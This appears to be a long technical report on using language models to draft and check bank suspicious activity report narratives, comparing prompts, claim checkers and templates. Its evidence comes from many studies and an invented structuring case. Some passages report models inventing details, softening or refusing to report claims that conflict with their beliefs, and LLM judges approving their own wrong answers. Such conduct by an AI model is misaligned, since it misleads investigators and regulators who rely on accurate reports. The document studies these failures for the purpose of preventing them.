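Larger models did better in both the Prague study and the phone reports that Das and colleagues checked. A comparison of two small models suggests that newer models also do better than older ones of the same size. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a system that answers medical questions for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. In one test, Gemma 3n and its successor, Gemma 4, each received the right guideline passages for 2,989 questions. Gemma 3n contradicted the passages or went beyond them in 6.3% to 6.7% of its answers, depending on the prompt, while Gemma 4 did so in 2.6% to 3.6%.

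*MAM-AI* concludes that the choice of model matters much more than the prompt, but its results for a third, much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, fit that conclusion less well. That model's rate was 3.7% under one prompt and 1.0% under another, and under the basic prompt it was hardly better than Gemma 4. The rates are also uncertain, because a second estimation method in the same paper gives rates from 19% to 96% and ranks Gemma 3n ahead of Gemma 4 under one prompt.

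Usman found large differences between models from the same company. When the models were asked in free prose about replies to a post they could not see, Claude Opus 4.8 invented nothing, Haiku 4.5 described the unseen reaction in 55% of trials, and Sonnet 4.6 did so in 98%, although Sonnet is larger and newer than Haiku. A bank that upgraded from Haiku to Sonnet to reduce fabrication would have increased it, at least on this task.

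One kind of unfaithfulness also seems to grow with a model's strength. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, asked 22 versions of language models to summarize pairs of documents that were identical except for the central claim. In each pair, one document agreed with what models generally treat as true and the other conflicted with it. Llama 3.1 8B was 7 percentage points less faithful to the conflicting documents, and the 70B version was 26 points less faithful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at 32 points. Changing the prompt didn't solve the problem, and asking the larger models to reason first often made it worse.

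These models softened, corrected or refused to report claims, which is different from inventing them. The gap was also close to zero on subjects where a model had no firm belief, and a customer's cash deposits are surely among those. The gap might matter in a case with extremist or abusive payment messages, where a model could tone down the evidence, but Zahraei and colleagues didn't test financial records.

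### What to put in the prompt

People who favor better prompts recommend several designs, each for a plausible reason. Most of these designs have a weakness that a bank should know about.

Adding an example narrative to the prompt worked for Hummingbird, probably by giving the model a closer pattern to follow, but the model can copy details from the example into its report. In *When Retrieval Hurts* (2026), a model wrote chest X-ray reports with other patients' reports as extra context. Reports from similar cases raised a clinical accuracy score from 0.20 to 0.40, but mismatched ones cut it to 0.04. The model also copied mentions of other patients' devices and medical histories, including "a large thyroid goiter as seen on prior CT". A bank can reduce this risk by replacing every name, date and amount in the example with a placeholder.

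A prompt can let the model write "not recorded in the file" when data is missing. If the report must say where the customer deposited the cash, the model can then answer without inventing a branch. The wording has to describe the file. The equally cautious-sounding "The customer gave no explanation" implies that somebody asked him, and the July file has no record of that.

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 nearly always used Usman's "insufficient evidence" option. In a further test, however, software forced five smaller open-weight models to fill in a valid form that included the option. Across 203 forms, they never used it in the three fields that described the unseen reaction.

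*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) describes a system that writes reports on computer intrusions. The system takes the opposite approach and leaves empty fields out of the prompt, on the theory that a visible blank makes the model more likely to fill it. That could work for a SAR only if the prompt also stopped asking for the missing information, but then the reader wouldn't learn that the bank had no record of it. The paper doesn't compare the two approaches.

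A prompt can tell the model to use generic wording when a specific detail is missing. *RECON* (Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi, 2026) used such a prompt to produce invented case files, some of them about financial fraud, for a test of how AI systems reason over long documents. Software set the facts, and a language model turned them into prose. The prompt prohibits business names, exact times, amounts and quoted speech that the facts don't contain, and adds: "Where a specific detail is not provided, describe it generically".

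General phrases give the model something to write where it might otherwise invent a name or a number, but they can be fabricated details too. "At a local branch" could be wrong in the July narrative, since the customer may have used a machine in a shopping center. One of the prompt's sample phrases, "earlier that evening", would be unsupported unless the facts mention an evening. Moharir and colleagues evidently didn't rely on the prompt alone, because they had software check each entry's times, names and evidence numbers and send failures back for rewriting. They don't report how many entries failed.

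A drafting system could write each part of a narrative separately, as the *RECON* model did with each entry. Each request would then contain fewer rules and less text. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found that unsupported content in summaries of long documents increases towards the end. This is another reason to keep each piece short, but a weaker one for SAR narratives, because most are already short. *JYVA at BeTraC* (2026) describes a system that queries a recorded consultation separately for each section of a medical note. Its developers think this probably keeps the note closer to the conversation, but they don't measure this effect separately.

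Splitting the work into sections or steps can also increase fabrication. A request for a section headed "Customer's explanation" has the same effect as a mandatory heading, so the system should send it only if the file contains an explanation. When Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 extract facts from the transcript before writing the note, serious hallucinations across 25 notes rose to 25, from 4 with one of their single-step prompts.

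### Two prompts for the July case

Here is a weak prompt for the July 2026 case. It contains a no-addition instruction, and it probably resembles what many people would write first:

> You are an expert financial crime investigator. Write a detailed and convincing SAR narrative about the case below. Explain who, what, when, where, how and why, and include the customer's explanation for the deposits. Use only the supplied data and add nothing.

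The last sentence conflicts with the one before it, because the file contains no branch or explanation. The phrase "detailed and convincing" also makes the model more likely to include the teller's note and the car sale.

A better prompt might read:

> Write the part of a SAR narrative that describes the transactions. Three or four sentences are enough. Base every statement on an entry in the case file. Copy dates and amounts exactly. Call each payment what the file calls it, "cash deposit" or "outgoing wire". The branch and customer contact fields are empty, so write "not recorded in the file" for each. Follow this pattern: "Between [date] and [date], the customer made [number] cash deposits of between [lowest amount] and [highest amount]. The branch is not recorded in the file. Contact with the customer about these deposits is not recorded in the file. On [date], the customer sent an outgoing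 wire of [amount]."

This version combines the four designs. The example contains only placeholders, and the general terms come from the file itself. The prompt lists the two gaps but leaves out instructions such as "do not invent a teller" because of the experiments with banned words. The explanation of why the activity is suspicious can come from a second request that includes this part as finished text. The pattern also omits the total, which the model could get wrong.

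Both prompts are invented and untested. The line about empty fields in the second prompt is true only of this case, so software would have to write a new one from each case file. If the software made a mistake, the prompt would instruct the model to report a conversation as missing even though the file recorded it.

The better prompt also does less about the sixth deposit, which doesn't fill an obvious gap. A study of clinical trial summaries suggests that models can make this kind of addition even when given a careful prompt. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write summaries of 150 to 200 words from seven fields of a trial's registry record. His prompts prohibited outside information and told the models to acknowledge missing data. He also used only records with the main fields filled in, so the models encountered few blanks.

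An annotator scored 51 of the outputs on six aspects of faithfulness, where 3 is fully faithful, 2 is a minor issue and 1 is a clear violation. The outputs scored lowest on avoiding unsupported claims, at 1.55. The exact score means little with a single annotator, and the prompts asked for summaries that would help doctors, patients or insurers make decisions, which may have encouraged the models to comment. Even so, the result counts against the view that better prompts and stronger models are enough, because the texts were short, the data was structured, the models were fairly recent and the prompt had most of the recommended features.

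A bank can test a model and a prompt on closed cases before choosing them, without settling the general question. It can delete a detail from the file, such as the branch or the record of a phone call, and check whether the draft supplies one anyway. JurisTech recommends a similar test with incomplete credit memos. Public rankings are a poor substitute, since the model that came last in JurisTech's test, Mimo V2.5 Pro, had the second-lowest hallucination rate on a well-known public benchmark.

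## The view that each claim must be checked after drafting

Even carefully prompted models, like those Williams tested, can add unsupported claims. One response is to expect every draft to contain fabricated details and use software to find them before an investigator reads it.

Hummingbird abandoned its first drafting tool because investigators would have had to recheck every sentence. Software that marks doubtful sentences removes that problem if it misses very few of them. Checking is also a narrower task than drafting, because the software only tests whether the case file supports each claim, one at a time.

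A typical checker works like this:

1. It splits the draft into claims.
2. It sorts the claims by type, because an amount needs a different test from a conversation.
3. It matches names, dates and amounts against the records.
4. It recalculates totals and other derived figures.
5. It searches the case file for passages that support the remaining claims.
6. It deletes, repairs or flags each claim that fails.

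Naik and colleagues' validation agent for SARs combines steps of this kind, but the measured results come from other tasks, mostly answering questions about company accounts. Like SARs, those tasks involve exact figures in structured records, but they seldom involve anything like a conversation with a customer.

### Splitting and sorting

One sentence often contains several claims. *ProvenanceTrace* (Saxena, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that reports a company's revenue and net income for the same quarter. The paper's prototype splits it into two claims and repeats the company and quarter in each, so that each makes sense on its own. A language model proposes the claims, and a second step compares them with the original sentence.

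Splitting a draft into claims incorrectly can hide a fabricated detail. For example, "He stated that the cash came from the sale of a car" is a claim about what the customer said. If the software shortens it to "the cash came from the sale of a car", the checker will look for evidence of a sale instead of a record of the customer's statement.

Letting the drafting model list its own claims is also risky. In *VERITYGATE*, Gupta (2026) tested a checker for explanations of credit card recommendations. The model writes the explanation and a list of its claims, including the names and numbers they use, and the checker examines only the list. Gupta acknowledges that the checker misses any name or number that the model mentions in the text but leaves off the list.

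*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), a system that answers questions about company filings, sorts claims into six types: numerical, temporal, entity-attribute (such as a person's job), comparative, regulatory and computational (such as a profit margin, which has to be calculated). In its test set, 97.3% of claims fitted exactly one type. But none of the six suits the teller's note or the car sale, so a checker for suspicious activity reports (SARs) would need another type for events and conversations.

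### The July draft under the checker

On the invented draft of the July case, a well-built checker would produce these results:

| Claims in the draft | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5: the five deposits | Find an entry with the same date, amount and payment type | Found |
| 6: each was below $10,000 | Compare each amount with $10,000 | Correct |
| 7: they totaled $48,600 | Add the five amounts | $46,800, so a contradiction |
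| 8: a further $9,300 on 15 July | Find a matching entry | None |
| 9: a teller's note of a visit | Search for notes and branch records | None |
| 10: the customer's account of a car sale | Search for records of contact | None |
| 11: the wire of $46,000 | Find a matching entry | Found |
| 12: it left one day after the last deposit | Subtract the dates | Correct |

Crude matching catches the sixth deposit, but other errors need a stricter match. Gupta's software accepts a number if it appears anywhere in the evidence, so it would pass "$9,700 on 6 July", although the file gives $9,400 for that day. A checker for SARs has to find the date, amount and payment type in the same row. It also has to ignore differences in format. Gupta's software compared numbers as text, so it rejected correct figures when the model wrote 2400.0 and the evidence had 2400.00.

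Catching the wrong total requires arithmetic. In *MM-ReportBench* (2026), a benchmark for reports written from tables, three language models each write a database query to recalculate a figure, and the claim passes if at least two agree within 1%. Guo and colleagues use a library of 47 financial formulas and allow a difference of 0.5%. The draft's total is 3.8% too high, so both methods should reject it, but both would accept a smaller error, such as $46,900. These tolerances make sense for rounded company accounts, but the total of five exact deposits should match to the dollar.

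A checker that looked only for contradictions would approve the sentences about the teller's note and the car sale. To catch them, it has to search for a source and treat an empty result as a failure. Developers often check claims with an entailment model, a classifier trained to decide whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. A suitably prompted LLM judge can do the same job, but here neither has a relevant passage to assess. Guo and colleagues label such claims "unverifiable" and do not count them as supported, because doing so would treat missing evidence as agreement.

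An empty result is meaningful only if the search covers all the records. If the bank keeps call notes in a system that the checker can't read, the checker will flag real conversations. Incomplete searches can also hide errors. When 24 analysts tried FinGround for four weeks, they found 27 errors that it had missed. More than half were calculated figures whose inputs were not in the passages it had retrieved.

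### Deleting, repairing or flagging

Software can safely correct the wrong total because the right figure can be calculated from the file. The sixth deposit, the teller's note and the car sale have no correct version to substitute. A model asked to rewrite the customer's explanation may invent another, so the only good fix is to delete the explanation.

Results from other tasks also suggest caution about automatic rewriting. Guo and colleagues examined 300 claims that FinGround had rewritten and found that 93.2% were faithful, while 4.1% introduced new errors. When three or more claims in an answer fail, FinGround rewrites the whole answer. The July draft has four faulty claims, so FinGround would replace its correct sentences too, and the checker would have to check the whole draft again.

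Gupta's software returns failed claims to the model with the specific reasons they failed, then drops any that still fail. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this raised the share of claims that passed from 52.1% to 54.3%. But the model also made fewer claims, so the average number of verified claims per explanation fell from 7.15 to 6.67. A suspicious activity report (SAR) revised this way could leave out a wire transfer.

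Flagging seems the safest default for SARs. The investigator sees the claim and the reason for the doubt, and a false alarm doesn't silently delete a true statement. The analysts who tried FinGround valued explanations most when they showed the exact conflict, such as a source figure beside the figure in the answer. Flagging takes more of the investigator's time than deletion, so its value depends on how often the flags are right.

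### Error rates in alert triage

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* reports the measurements closest to SAR work, although its models sorted alerts instead of drafting reports. Its main dataset contains over 16 million synthetic transactions and 20,000 alerts, which researchers generated from a statistical model of confidential data from Spar Nord, a Danish bank. The models had to recommend dismissing, monitoring or escalating each alert, and give reasons.

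The plain model received only a summary of the alert and some transactions. A second version also retrieved policies, customer information and similar past cases, each with an identifier that the model had to cite. The full system added "counterfactual checks", which change or remove a piece of evidence and test whether the recommendation and reasons change accordingly. In the July case, such a check might remove the wire and test whether the model still cites it.

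| System | Numerical errors | Invented policy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| With retrieved evidence | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| With retrieved evidence and further checks | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The paper credits the last improvement to the counterfactual checks and a verifier, which compares citations, amounts and dates with the evidence and sends failures back for correction. But according to the paper's description of the experiment, the verifier ran on every system that used a language model. If so, the last improvement came only from adding the counterfactual checks. The verifier was also supposed to reject citations to nonexistent evidence, yet 38% of the plain model's citations were to evidence that didn't exist. The experiment therefore can't show how much checking after drafting contributed.

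Most of the improvement came from retrieved evidence, and a model drafting a suspicious activity report (SAR) already has the case file in its prompt. The paper doesn't name its models or say whether the rates refer to alerts or statements. It also defines a rate for sentences that introduce facts absent from the cited evidence. That rate would be the closest match to fabricated details, but the paper reports no result for it.

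### How many errors a checker finds

Guo and colleagues give much clearer figures for detection. Their test set, FinHalu, contains 1,200 answers about company filings written by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which they split into 4,847 claims. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are really faulty, and recall is the share of faulty claims that the checker flags. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

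| Checker | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers | 69.4% | 76.5% | 72.8% |
| FActScore, which splits claims but treats them all alike | 74.2% | 79.3% | 76.7% |
| FinGround's small model | 92.7% | 90.2% | 91.4% |
| GPT-4o, which supplied that model's training labels | 94.1% | 95.9% | 95.0% |

The small model has 8 billion parameters, so a bank could run it on its own computers. It scored about the same (90.8%) when judged against human experts' labels on 200 of the examples. On answers written by Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 models, its score fell to about 88%.

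These are good results, but claims the checker doesn't flag can still be wrong. If it had the same recall on SARs and caught each error independently, it would find all four errors in the July draft about 66% of the time (0.902⁴). Recall fell to 71.4% for wrong figures within 5% of the true value. The $48,600 total is in that range, which is a good reason to add up the deposits in ordinary code.

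False alarms become a bigger problem as drafts improve. Suppose a draft has a hundred claims, one of them fabricated, and the checker wrongly flags 6% of the sound ones, about the false-positive rate that Guo and colleagues report. The checker will flag around six sound claims and probably the fabricated one. Reviewing seven claims is much quicker than reviewing a hundred, but the saving depends on not rechecking the other 93, and a checker with 90% recall misses one in ten fabricated details.

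### Refusing to approve without proof

A checker can miss fewer errors by approving a claim only when it can prove it. Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026), in *VeriFin*, apply this rule to numerical answers about company accounts. Their system works in five steps:

1. A language model reads the question and proposes the figures and the formula needed to answer it.
2. Software finds each figure in the machine-readable data that companies file with their accounts, matching the concept, period and unit.
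3. Software confirms the formula from the question, the filing or a list of standard definitions, without relying on the answer.
4. A solver, a program that tests whether mathematical conditions can all hold at once, checks the answer against the figures and the formula.
5. The system accepts the answer, rejects it, or abstains if a figure or formula is missing.

The condition for acceptance is:

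|f(x₁, …, xₙ) − v| ≤ τ

Here the x values are the filed figures, f is the formula, v is the answer, and τ is half a unit in the last digit the filing reports. For the July total, f is a sum and τ would be 50 cents. The totals $46,800 and $48,600 differ by $1,800, so the system would reject the claim.

Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on answers from six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, to three sets of questions. VeriFin accepted no answer known to be wrong in any of the 18 combinations of model and question set. Two of the sets somewhat favored the system, because the researchers built one from the same filed calculations that VeriFin uses and wrote 19 of the 59 entries in VeriFin's list of financial measures specifically for the other. On the third set, VeriFin reached no verdict on 20% to 38% of the questions.

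VeriFin also rejected correct answers, in one case because it compared a 2025 figure with 2026 data. It makes sense for a bank to accept these false alarms, since an unnecessary flag does less harm than an invented deposit in a filed report. But VeriFin checks only numbers, so its results don't show how well a checker would handle the car sale.

Specific feedback may also make repairs more successful. When the researchers only asked Qwen3-30B to correct rejected answers about filings, it fixed 6.5% of them. When they told it which figures and calculation conflicted with its answer, it fixed 46.3% on the first attempt. The two tests used different groups of answers, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

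### Comparing drafts without the case file

Some methods need no source text. They have the model answer the same prompt several times, on the theory that it will repeat what it knows but vary what it makes up. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, a study by researchers at the US bank BNY, tested a standard version called semantic entropy. Software groups the answers by meaning and calculates:

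SE = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If ten drafts all mean the same thing, the score is 0. If seven say the customer sold a car and three say he inherited money, the score is 0.61, and the disagreement suggests the model is guessing.

The method did poorly on summaries of synthetic financial texts, some about money laundering enforcement. Pawar and colleagues had filled the texts with similar names and figures. In 99% of the cases with a hallucination, all the samples fell into one group, so the score was zero. For GPT-5.4, the standard score separated faulty summaries from sound ones no better than chance. A variant that measures degrees of similarity did better, reaching 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

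The length of the texts probably explains part of this failure, since two narratives that differ in one deposit have almost the same overall meaning. A model may also well invent the same stock details in every draft of a SAR, which would make them hard to detect by comparing drafts. Pawar and colleagues intended their methods for tasks with no trusted source to check against, but a bank has the case file, which is better evidence than other drafts.

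### When the judge makes the writer's mistakes

An LLM judge may accept an invented detail for the same reasons that the drafting model produced it. Hall and colleagues compared VeriFin with an LLM judge, apparently the same model that had written the answers. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 456 of its roughly 470 wrong answers on one set of questions. GPT-5.5 gave far fewer wrong answers, but on the third set it accepted nearly all of its wrong answers, 31 in total.

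The results only partly support using a different model as the judge. An existing checking method with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge accepted only 55 of Llama's wrong answers, but it accepted 30 of GPT-5.5's wrong answers to the third set, almost as many as GPT-5.5 itself did. That method also used different prompts and searched the filings differently, so the change of model may not explain all of the improvement on Llama's answers.

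Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) identified one of these blind spots in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*. They asked four models from 2024 to list the unsupported statements in news summaries, and the best reached an F1 of only 0.67. The models most often missed additions that were true but absent from the article, such as the name of an asteroid that a spacecraft had visited. When annotators replaced such details with false ones, GPT-4o caught 88.1% of the false details. The models seem to have accepted the true additions because they matched information from training.

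In a SAR, this weakness would mainly affect public facts, such as a sanctions listing that the case file doesn't mention. The low scores may also reflect the age of the models, but they are still a reason not to assume that splitting a text into claims is enough to make checking reliable. Across the four models, splitting the summary first gave an average F1 of 0.55, while asking the model to reason through the whole text gave 0.60.

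A bank can make it harder for the judge to approve unsupported claims by requiring it to name the entry that supports each claim and using ordinary code to confirm that the entry exists. To approve the claim about the car sale, the judge would have to invent an entry, which the code would catch, or name an irrelevant one.

### Real entries that support something else

The irrelevant entry is a serious problem, because a genuine figure can support the wrong sentence. Zhu, White and colleagues (2026), in *NumTrace*, measured this problem with 540 questions about US financial filings. They traced each number in the models' answers to its source and gave it three separate verdicts:

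- **Value:** the digits and any arithmetic match the source.
- **Binding:** the number refers to the right entity, concept, period, unit and scope.
- **Support:** an authoritative source backs both the number and what it refers to.

In one answer, GPT-6 Astra reported that the Point72 investment group held 256 shares in the video game company Take-Two. The filings list 256 shares for one firm in the group, but the whole group held 2,854,645.

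Errors in which the value passes but the binding fails made up 82% of the failing claims for Claude Opus 5.5, 77% for GPT-6 Astra and 68% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The definition also covers correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. Without those cases, the shares are 72%, 62% and 54%, so the pattern doesn't depend on including them. These current models rarely miscopied a number, and a tool that only checked whether each number appeared in the source would have missed most of their errors.

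If the brother of the customer in the July file had made similar deposits at the same bank, a draft could attribute one brother's deposit to the other while getting every date and amount right. Matching whole rows, including the account holder, would catch this. Totals across several people are harder to check because the software must also determine whose accounts belong in the sum. On questions about the combined holdings of related firms, about 91% of the numbers passed the value check, but fewer than half passed the binding check.

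### Inferences that a checker rejects

A checker strict enough to catch the car sale may also reject legitimate inferences, such as the sentence about structuring. In the news summaries that Peisakhovsky and colleagues studied, failing to recognize a valid deduction was one of the two most common causes of false alarms. The other was treating an omission as an unsupported statement, although the prompt told the models to examine only the statements in the summary. Cautious words such as "approximately" accounted for 52% of FinGround's false alarms, so a checker might well flag "about $47,000" in the July case.

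Faults in the checking software can look like faults in the draft. Zhu and colleagues inspected claims by Claude that their software had marked as failures, and found 18 kinds of mistake in the software, including misread dates. Fixing these mistakes raised Claude's pass rate for binding from 70.8% to 93.8% without any change to its answers. A financial analyst's review suggested that the corrected software still misjudged about 20% of the claims it failed for binding and about 5% of those it passed.

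Written rules can allow the inferences that SARs need. A bank could accept "consistent with structuring" whenever software finds several cash deposits below $10,000 that together exceed that amount, and still flag "the customer split the cash to avoid a report". Gupta's software has rules like this, which require each type of claim to cite a particular type of evidence, and the models struggled to satisfy them. Every claim by Claude Sonnet 4.6 that still failed after a round of repairs broke one of these rules, and only one of those claims also contained a number that the software didn't recognize. Gupta describes these failures as rejections by the software, which don't show that the sentences were false. Before relying on such rules, a bank could run them on old narratives that its investigators wrote and checked, and count how many sound sentences they reject.

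## The view that software should supply the facts

Guo and colleagues' small checker missed about one in ten faulty claims, and whatever a checker misses goes on to the investigator. A bank could instead stop the model from stating any fact that someone could look up. The July deposits are already in the bank's database, and ordinary code can reliably copy them into a sentence. On this view, a language model should supply at most the wording.

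Four designs follow this idea. In order from the tightest control over the text to the loosest, they are fixed templates, sentences with placeholders that code fills, output limited to values in the case file, and a human author with an AI checker.

### Fixed templates

A template is a text with gaps that code fills from the database. One for structuring might read: "Between {first date} and {last date}, the customer made {number} cash deposits, each below $10,000." This method uses no language model, so it can't add invented details such as a teller or a car. But somebody has to write and maintain a template for every kind of case.

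Language models can do much of that writing in advance. Lango and Dušek (2025), in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, used several language model agents to design, write and test Python programs that turn facts such as "Chopin, birthplace, Poland" into sentences. The finished programs run without a model. Annotators read 100 texts from programs written by GPT-4.1 and found no hallucinations. When the researchers prompted Llama 3.3 70B to write the texts directly, 5% contained unsupported facts.

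An LLM judge found a smaller difference on the full test set, flagging additions in 2.9% of the programs' texts and 4.4% of Llama's. On two of three further test sets, it flagged slightly more in the programs' texts than in Llama's. Some of these flags may be the judge's mistakes. But a rule can also word a fact wrongly, and the program then repeats the error every time it applies the rule.

### Placeholders that code fills

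In a looser design, the model writes the sentences but puts a placeholder wherever a value belongs, and code inserts the value. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*. In summaries of basketball games, more than 99% of the placeholders pointed to the right field. When they instead searched the text for values that matched the table, they found the right field less than half the time, probably because many fields in a basketball table contain the same number.

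With placeholders, a model might write the July 2026 case like this:

> Between {first_deposit.date} and {last_deposit.date}, the customer made {deposit_count} cash deposits totaling {deposit_total}. Each deposit was below {reporting_threshold}. On {wire.date}, he sent a wire of {wire.amount}. This activity is consistent with structuring.

Code would turn this into:

> Between 6 July 2026 and 17 July 2026, the customer made 5 cash deposits totaling $46,800. Each deposit was below $10,000. On 18 July 2026, he sent a wire of $46,000. This activity is consistent with structuring.

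Code counts and adds the deposits, so the total can't come out as $48,600. A placeholder for a sixth deposit would have no entry to point to. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' software can print "undefined" in that case, but a bank would do better to reject the draft. The bank should also reject any amount or date outside a placeholder, because the model could otherwise type "$9,300" as ordinary text.

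These rules don't stop the model from writing this:

> The customer told the teller that the {deposit_total} came from the sale of a car.

Code would insert the correct amount, $46,800, into an invented conversation. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge that the text around an accurate reference can still be wrong. In a SAR, the correct amount might even make the invented sentence more convincing.

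### Fixing the claims before the model writes

Placeholders leave the model to decide which facts to report and how strongly to word them. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance Before Prose*, gave those decisions to code. Their system first builds a list of permitted claims, then prints the numbers itself and lets the model write only short linking passages. An entry for the July case might look like this:

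| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Source | Entries for 6, 8, 10, 14 and 17 July |
| Numbers | 5 deposits, $46,800 |
| Direction | Into the account |
| Permitted wording | "consistent with structuring" |
| Forbidden wording | "to avoid a report" |

Fan and colleagues tested the method on reports about clinical trials and brain scans, using Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They compared it with free writing and with a template in which the model chose the values for each slot.

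| Measure | Free writing | Template filled by the model | Claims fixed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial reports with an invented statistical result | 5.9% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Trial reports that reversed the direction of a result | 12.0% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Unsupported statements per brain-scan report | 1.65 | 2.33 | 0.53 |
| Overlap between the numbers in repeated brain-scan reports | 32% | 61% | 99% |

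The middle column shows that a template gives limited protection if the model supplies the values. The code printed whatever the model put in the slots, including results that were not in the data. In a SAR, an error like the reversed results could turn money received into money sent.

Even when the claims were fixed in advance, reviewers found about one unsupported statement for every two brain-scan reports. These statements were presumably in the linking passages, the only text the model still wrote. The reviewers belonged to the research team but didn't know which method had produced each text.

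Settling the claims before writing was also faster than checking them afterwards. With DeepSeek as the writer, a brain-scan report typically took 77 seconds, compared with 112 for free writing and 295 for a draft followed by a check and revision. However, these times don't include defining the types of claim and their rules. Fan and colleagues note that each new subject needs its own, so a bank would have to write a set for financial crime.

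### Limiting output to values in the file

Another design lets the model write the values but blocks any token that would lead to a value not in the case file. After "$9,", for example, the July file allows only 2, 4, 6 or 7 as the next digit, so the model can't write $9,300.

The model could still write "$9,700 on 6 July", because the amount and the date both appear in the file, though in different rows. The block would also stop the model from writing the correct total of $46,800, unless code first calculated it and added it to the permitted values. Like any other way of blocking words, the block does nothing about the car sale.

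*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025), a World Bank proposal, applies the restriction when software displays the text. The model attaches to each number a reference to a record that gives the value, the unit, the date and what the number describes. The display software, which is separate from the model, compares the number with the record and marks the number as verified if they match. The model can't fake the mark because only the display software can add it.

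The scheme works only if the model attaches references, since a correct number without one stays unmarked. It also covers only numbers, and Solatorio warns that readers may take a mark as a guarantee of the whole statement. The $46,800 in the sentence about the car sale, for example, would get a mark. For a SAR, the marks would help the investigator but not the police, who receive the narrative as plain text.

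### A human author with an AI checker

The loosest design puts no technical limit on the text. The investigator writes the narrative and the model only reviews it, as in the editor that Hummingbird tried. A detail the model invents can then reach the report only if the investigator accepts it as a correction.

The checker can also use code to verify the facts. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026) describes such a checker for clinical trial reports, in which a language model interprets labels worded differently across tables and programmed rules do the numerical and logical checks. In the July case, the model would identify "the transfer" in the investigator's sentence as the wire of 18 July, and code would compare the amounts. The bank gives up the time that automatic drafting might have saved.

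### Statements that need a score

All the technical limits so far work best on numbers. *SCAFDS* (Uddin, 2026), a proposal from May 2026, tries to control whole statements. It describes a system for detecting fraud that spreads between banks, in which GPT-4o drafts the SAR narratives. The system is supposed to suppress any statement that lacks a high enough score from the fraud-detection models.

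The type of score depends on the statement:

- **A transaction** needs a high SHAP value, which measures how much a feature contributed to the fraud model's output.
- **A relationship between two banks** needs a record of fraud reports at one bank coinciding with reports at the other.
- **A pattern over time** needs a high attention weight, which shows how heavily the model relied on that point in the sequence.

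SHAP values add up to the model's output:

score = average score + contribution of feature 1 + contribution of feature 2 + …

Suppose a fraud model gives the average customer 10 points out of 100 and the July customer 85. The deposits just under $10,000 might add 50 points, the wire might add 30, and the small number of transactions might subtract 5.

The 30 points measure how much the wire influenced the fraud model. They would be the same whatever GPT-4o wrote about the wire, so "He wired $46,000 to his brother" could pass even though the July file names no recipient. The rule can also remove true statements. The customer made few transactions, which counts in his favor, but that fact's low value would keep it out of the narrative.

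Uddin's test of the narratives was limited and used only synthetic data. In the main result, 60% of statements could be traced to a sufficient score. This figure is the average for three types of score (30%, 50% and 100%), and it depends largely on the thresholds. The SHAP threshold admits the top 30% of values by definition. The threshold for attention weights is 0.063, but Uddin describes four weights that add up to 1, so the largest is always at least 0.25. Uddin acknowledges that the 100% results from the design. If the system had really suppressed every statement with a low score, all the remaining statements would have passed.

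Only 57.7% of the amounts, dates and institution identifiers in the generated reports matched the synthetic data. Software filling in placeholders would have copied these values directly. Uddin left a comparison with unrestricted drafts for future work and did not report how many sentences were unsupported, so there is no evidence that the scores reduce fabrication.

### A template that reported nonexistent evidence

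Code can fill a template with the right value and still produce a false sentence. The system in *KONTOGRAPH* (August 2026) did this when it wrote "The alert rests on 0 related payment(s)".

The system monitors simulated German payments and explains its alerts with counterfactuals, which describe changes that would have prevented them. Some counterfactuals name particular payments, stating for example that the risk score would have stayed below the threshold without two specific transfers. Others change a summary figure, such as a customer's total spending, and name no payments. The system used the same template for both, so for the second kind, code inserted a correct payment count of zero into wording meant for named payments.

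In the repaired version, code chooses the wording based on the type of counterfactual. A bank could prevent similar errors by listing the required fields in each template and stopping the template from running if any are empty. Otherwise, a template that began "The customer explained that" would turn July's empty contact field into a broken sentence about a conversation that the file doesn't record.

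The data that software supplies can also be wrong. In the same project, a database query that counted an account's earlier payments returned 1 instead of 0 for a new account, which the paper calls a "fabricated history of size one". Another error gave the system payments received when it had requested payments sent. Both errors passed code review before automated tests caught them. They affected data for fraud detection, but a SAR template that used the first query would have reported a nonexistent earlier payment for every new customer.

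Errors in the code affect every report that uses it, but they are easier to fix than details a model invents, because developers can reproduce the error, correct it once and run the old cases again.

### What the control costs

Hand-written templates take a lot of work and can "sound robotic", as Torroba Hennigen and colleagues put it. The evidence on the fluency of text from model-written programs is mixed. Human annotators found awkward or ungrammatical text in 19% of the outputs from Lango and Dušek's programs and 22% of Llama's. On another test set, an LLM judge rated 73% of the programs' texts as grammatical, compared with 98% of Llama's.

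Stiff wording hardly matters in a list of deposits, but generic wording is a problem when the narrative has to explain why the activity is suspicious. FinCEN warns filers that a SAR with a blank narrative covers only who, what, when and where, and a sentence that fits every structuring case adds little to that. Fixed text works better for standard requirements. According to the FFIEC, a council of US banking regulators, FinCEN has asked banks to include certain key terms in narratives. Code can insert those terms reliably.

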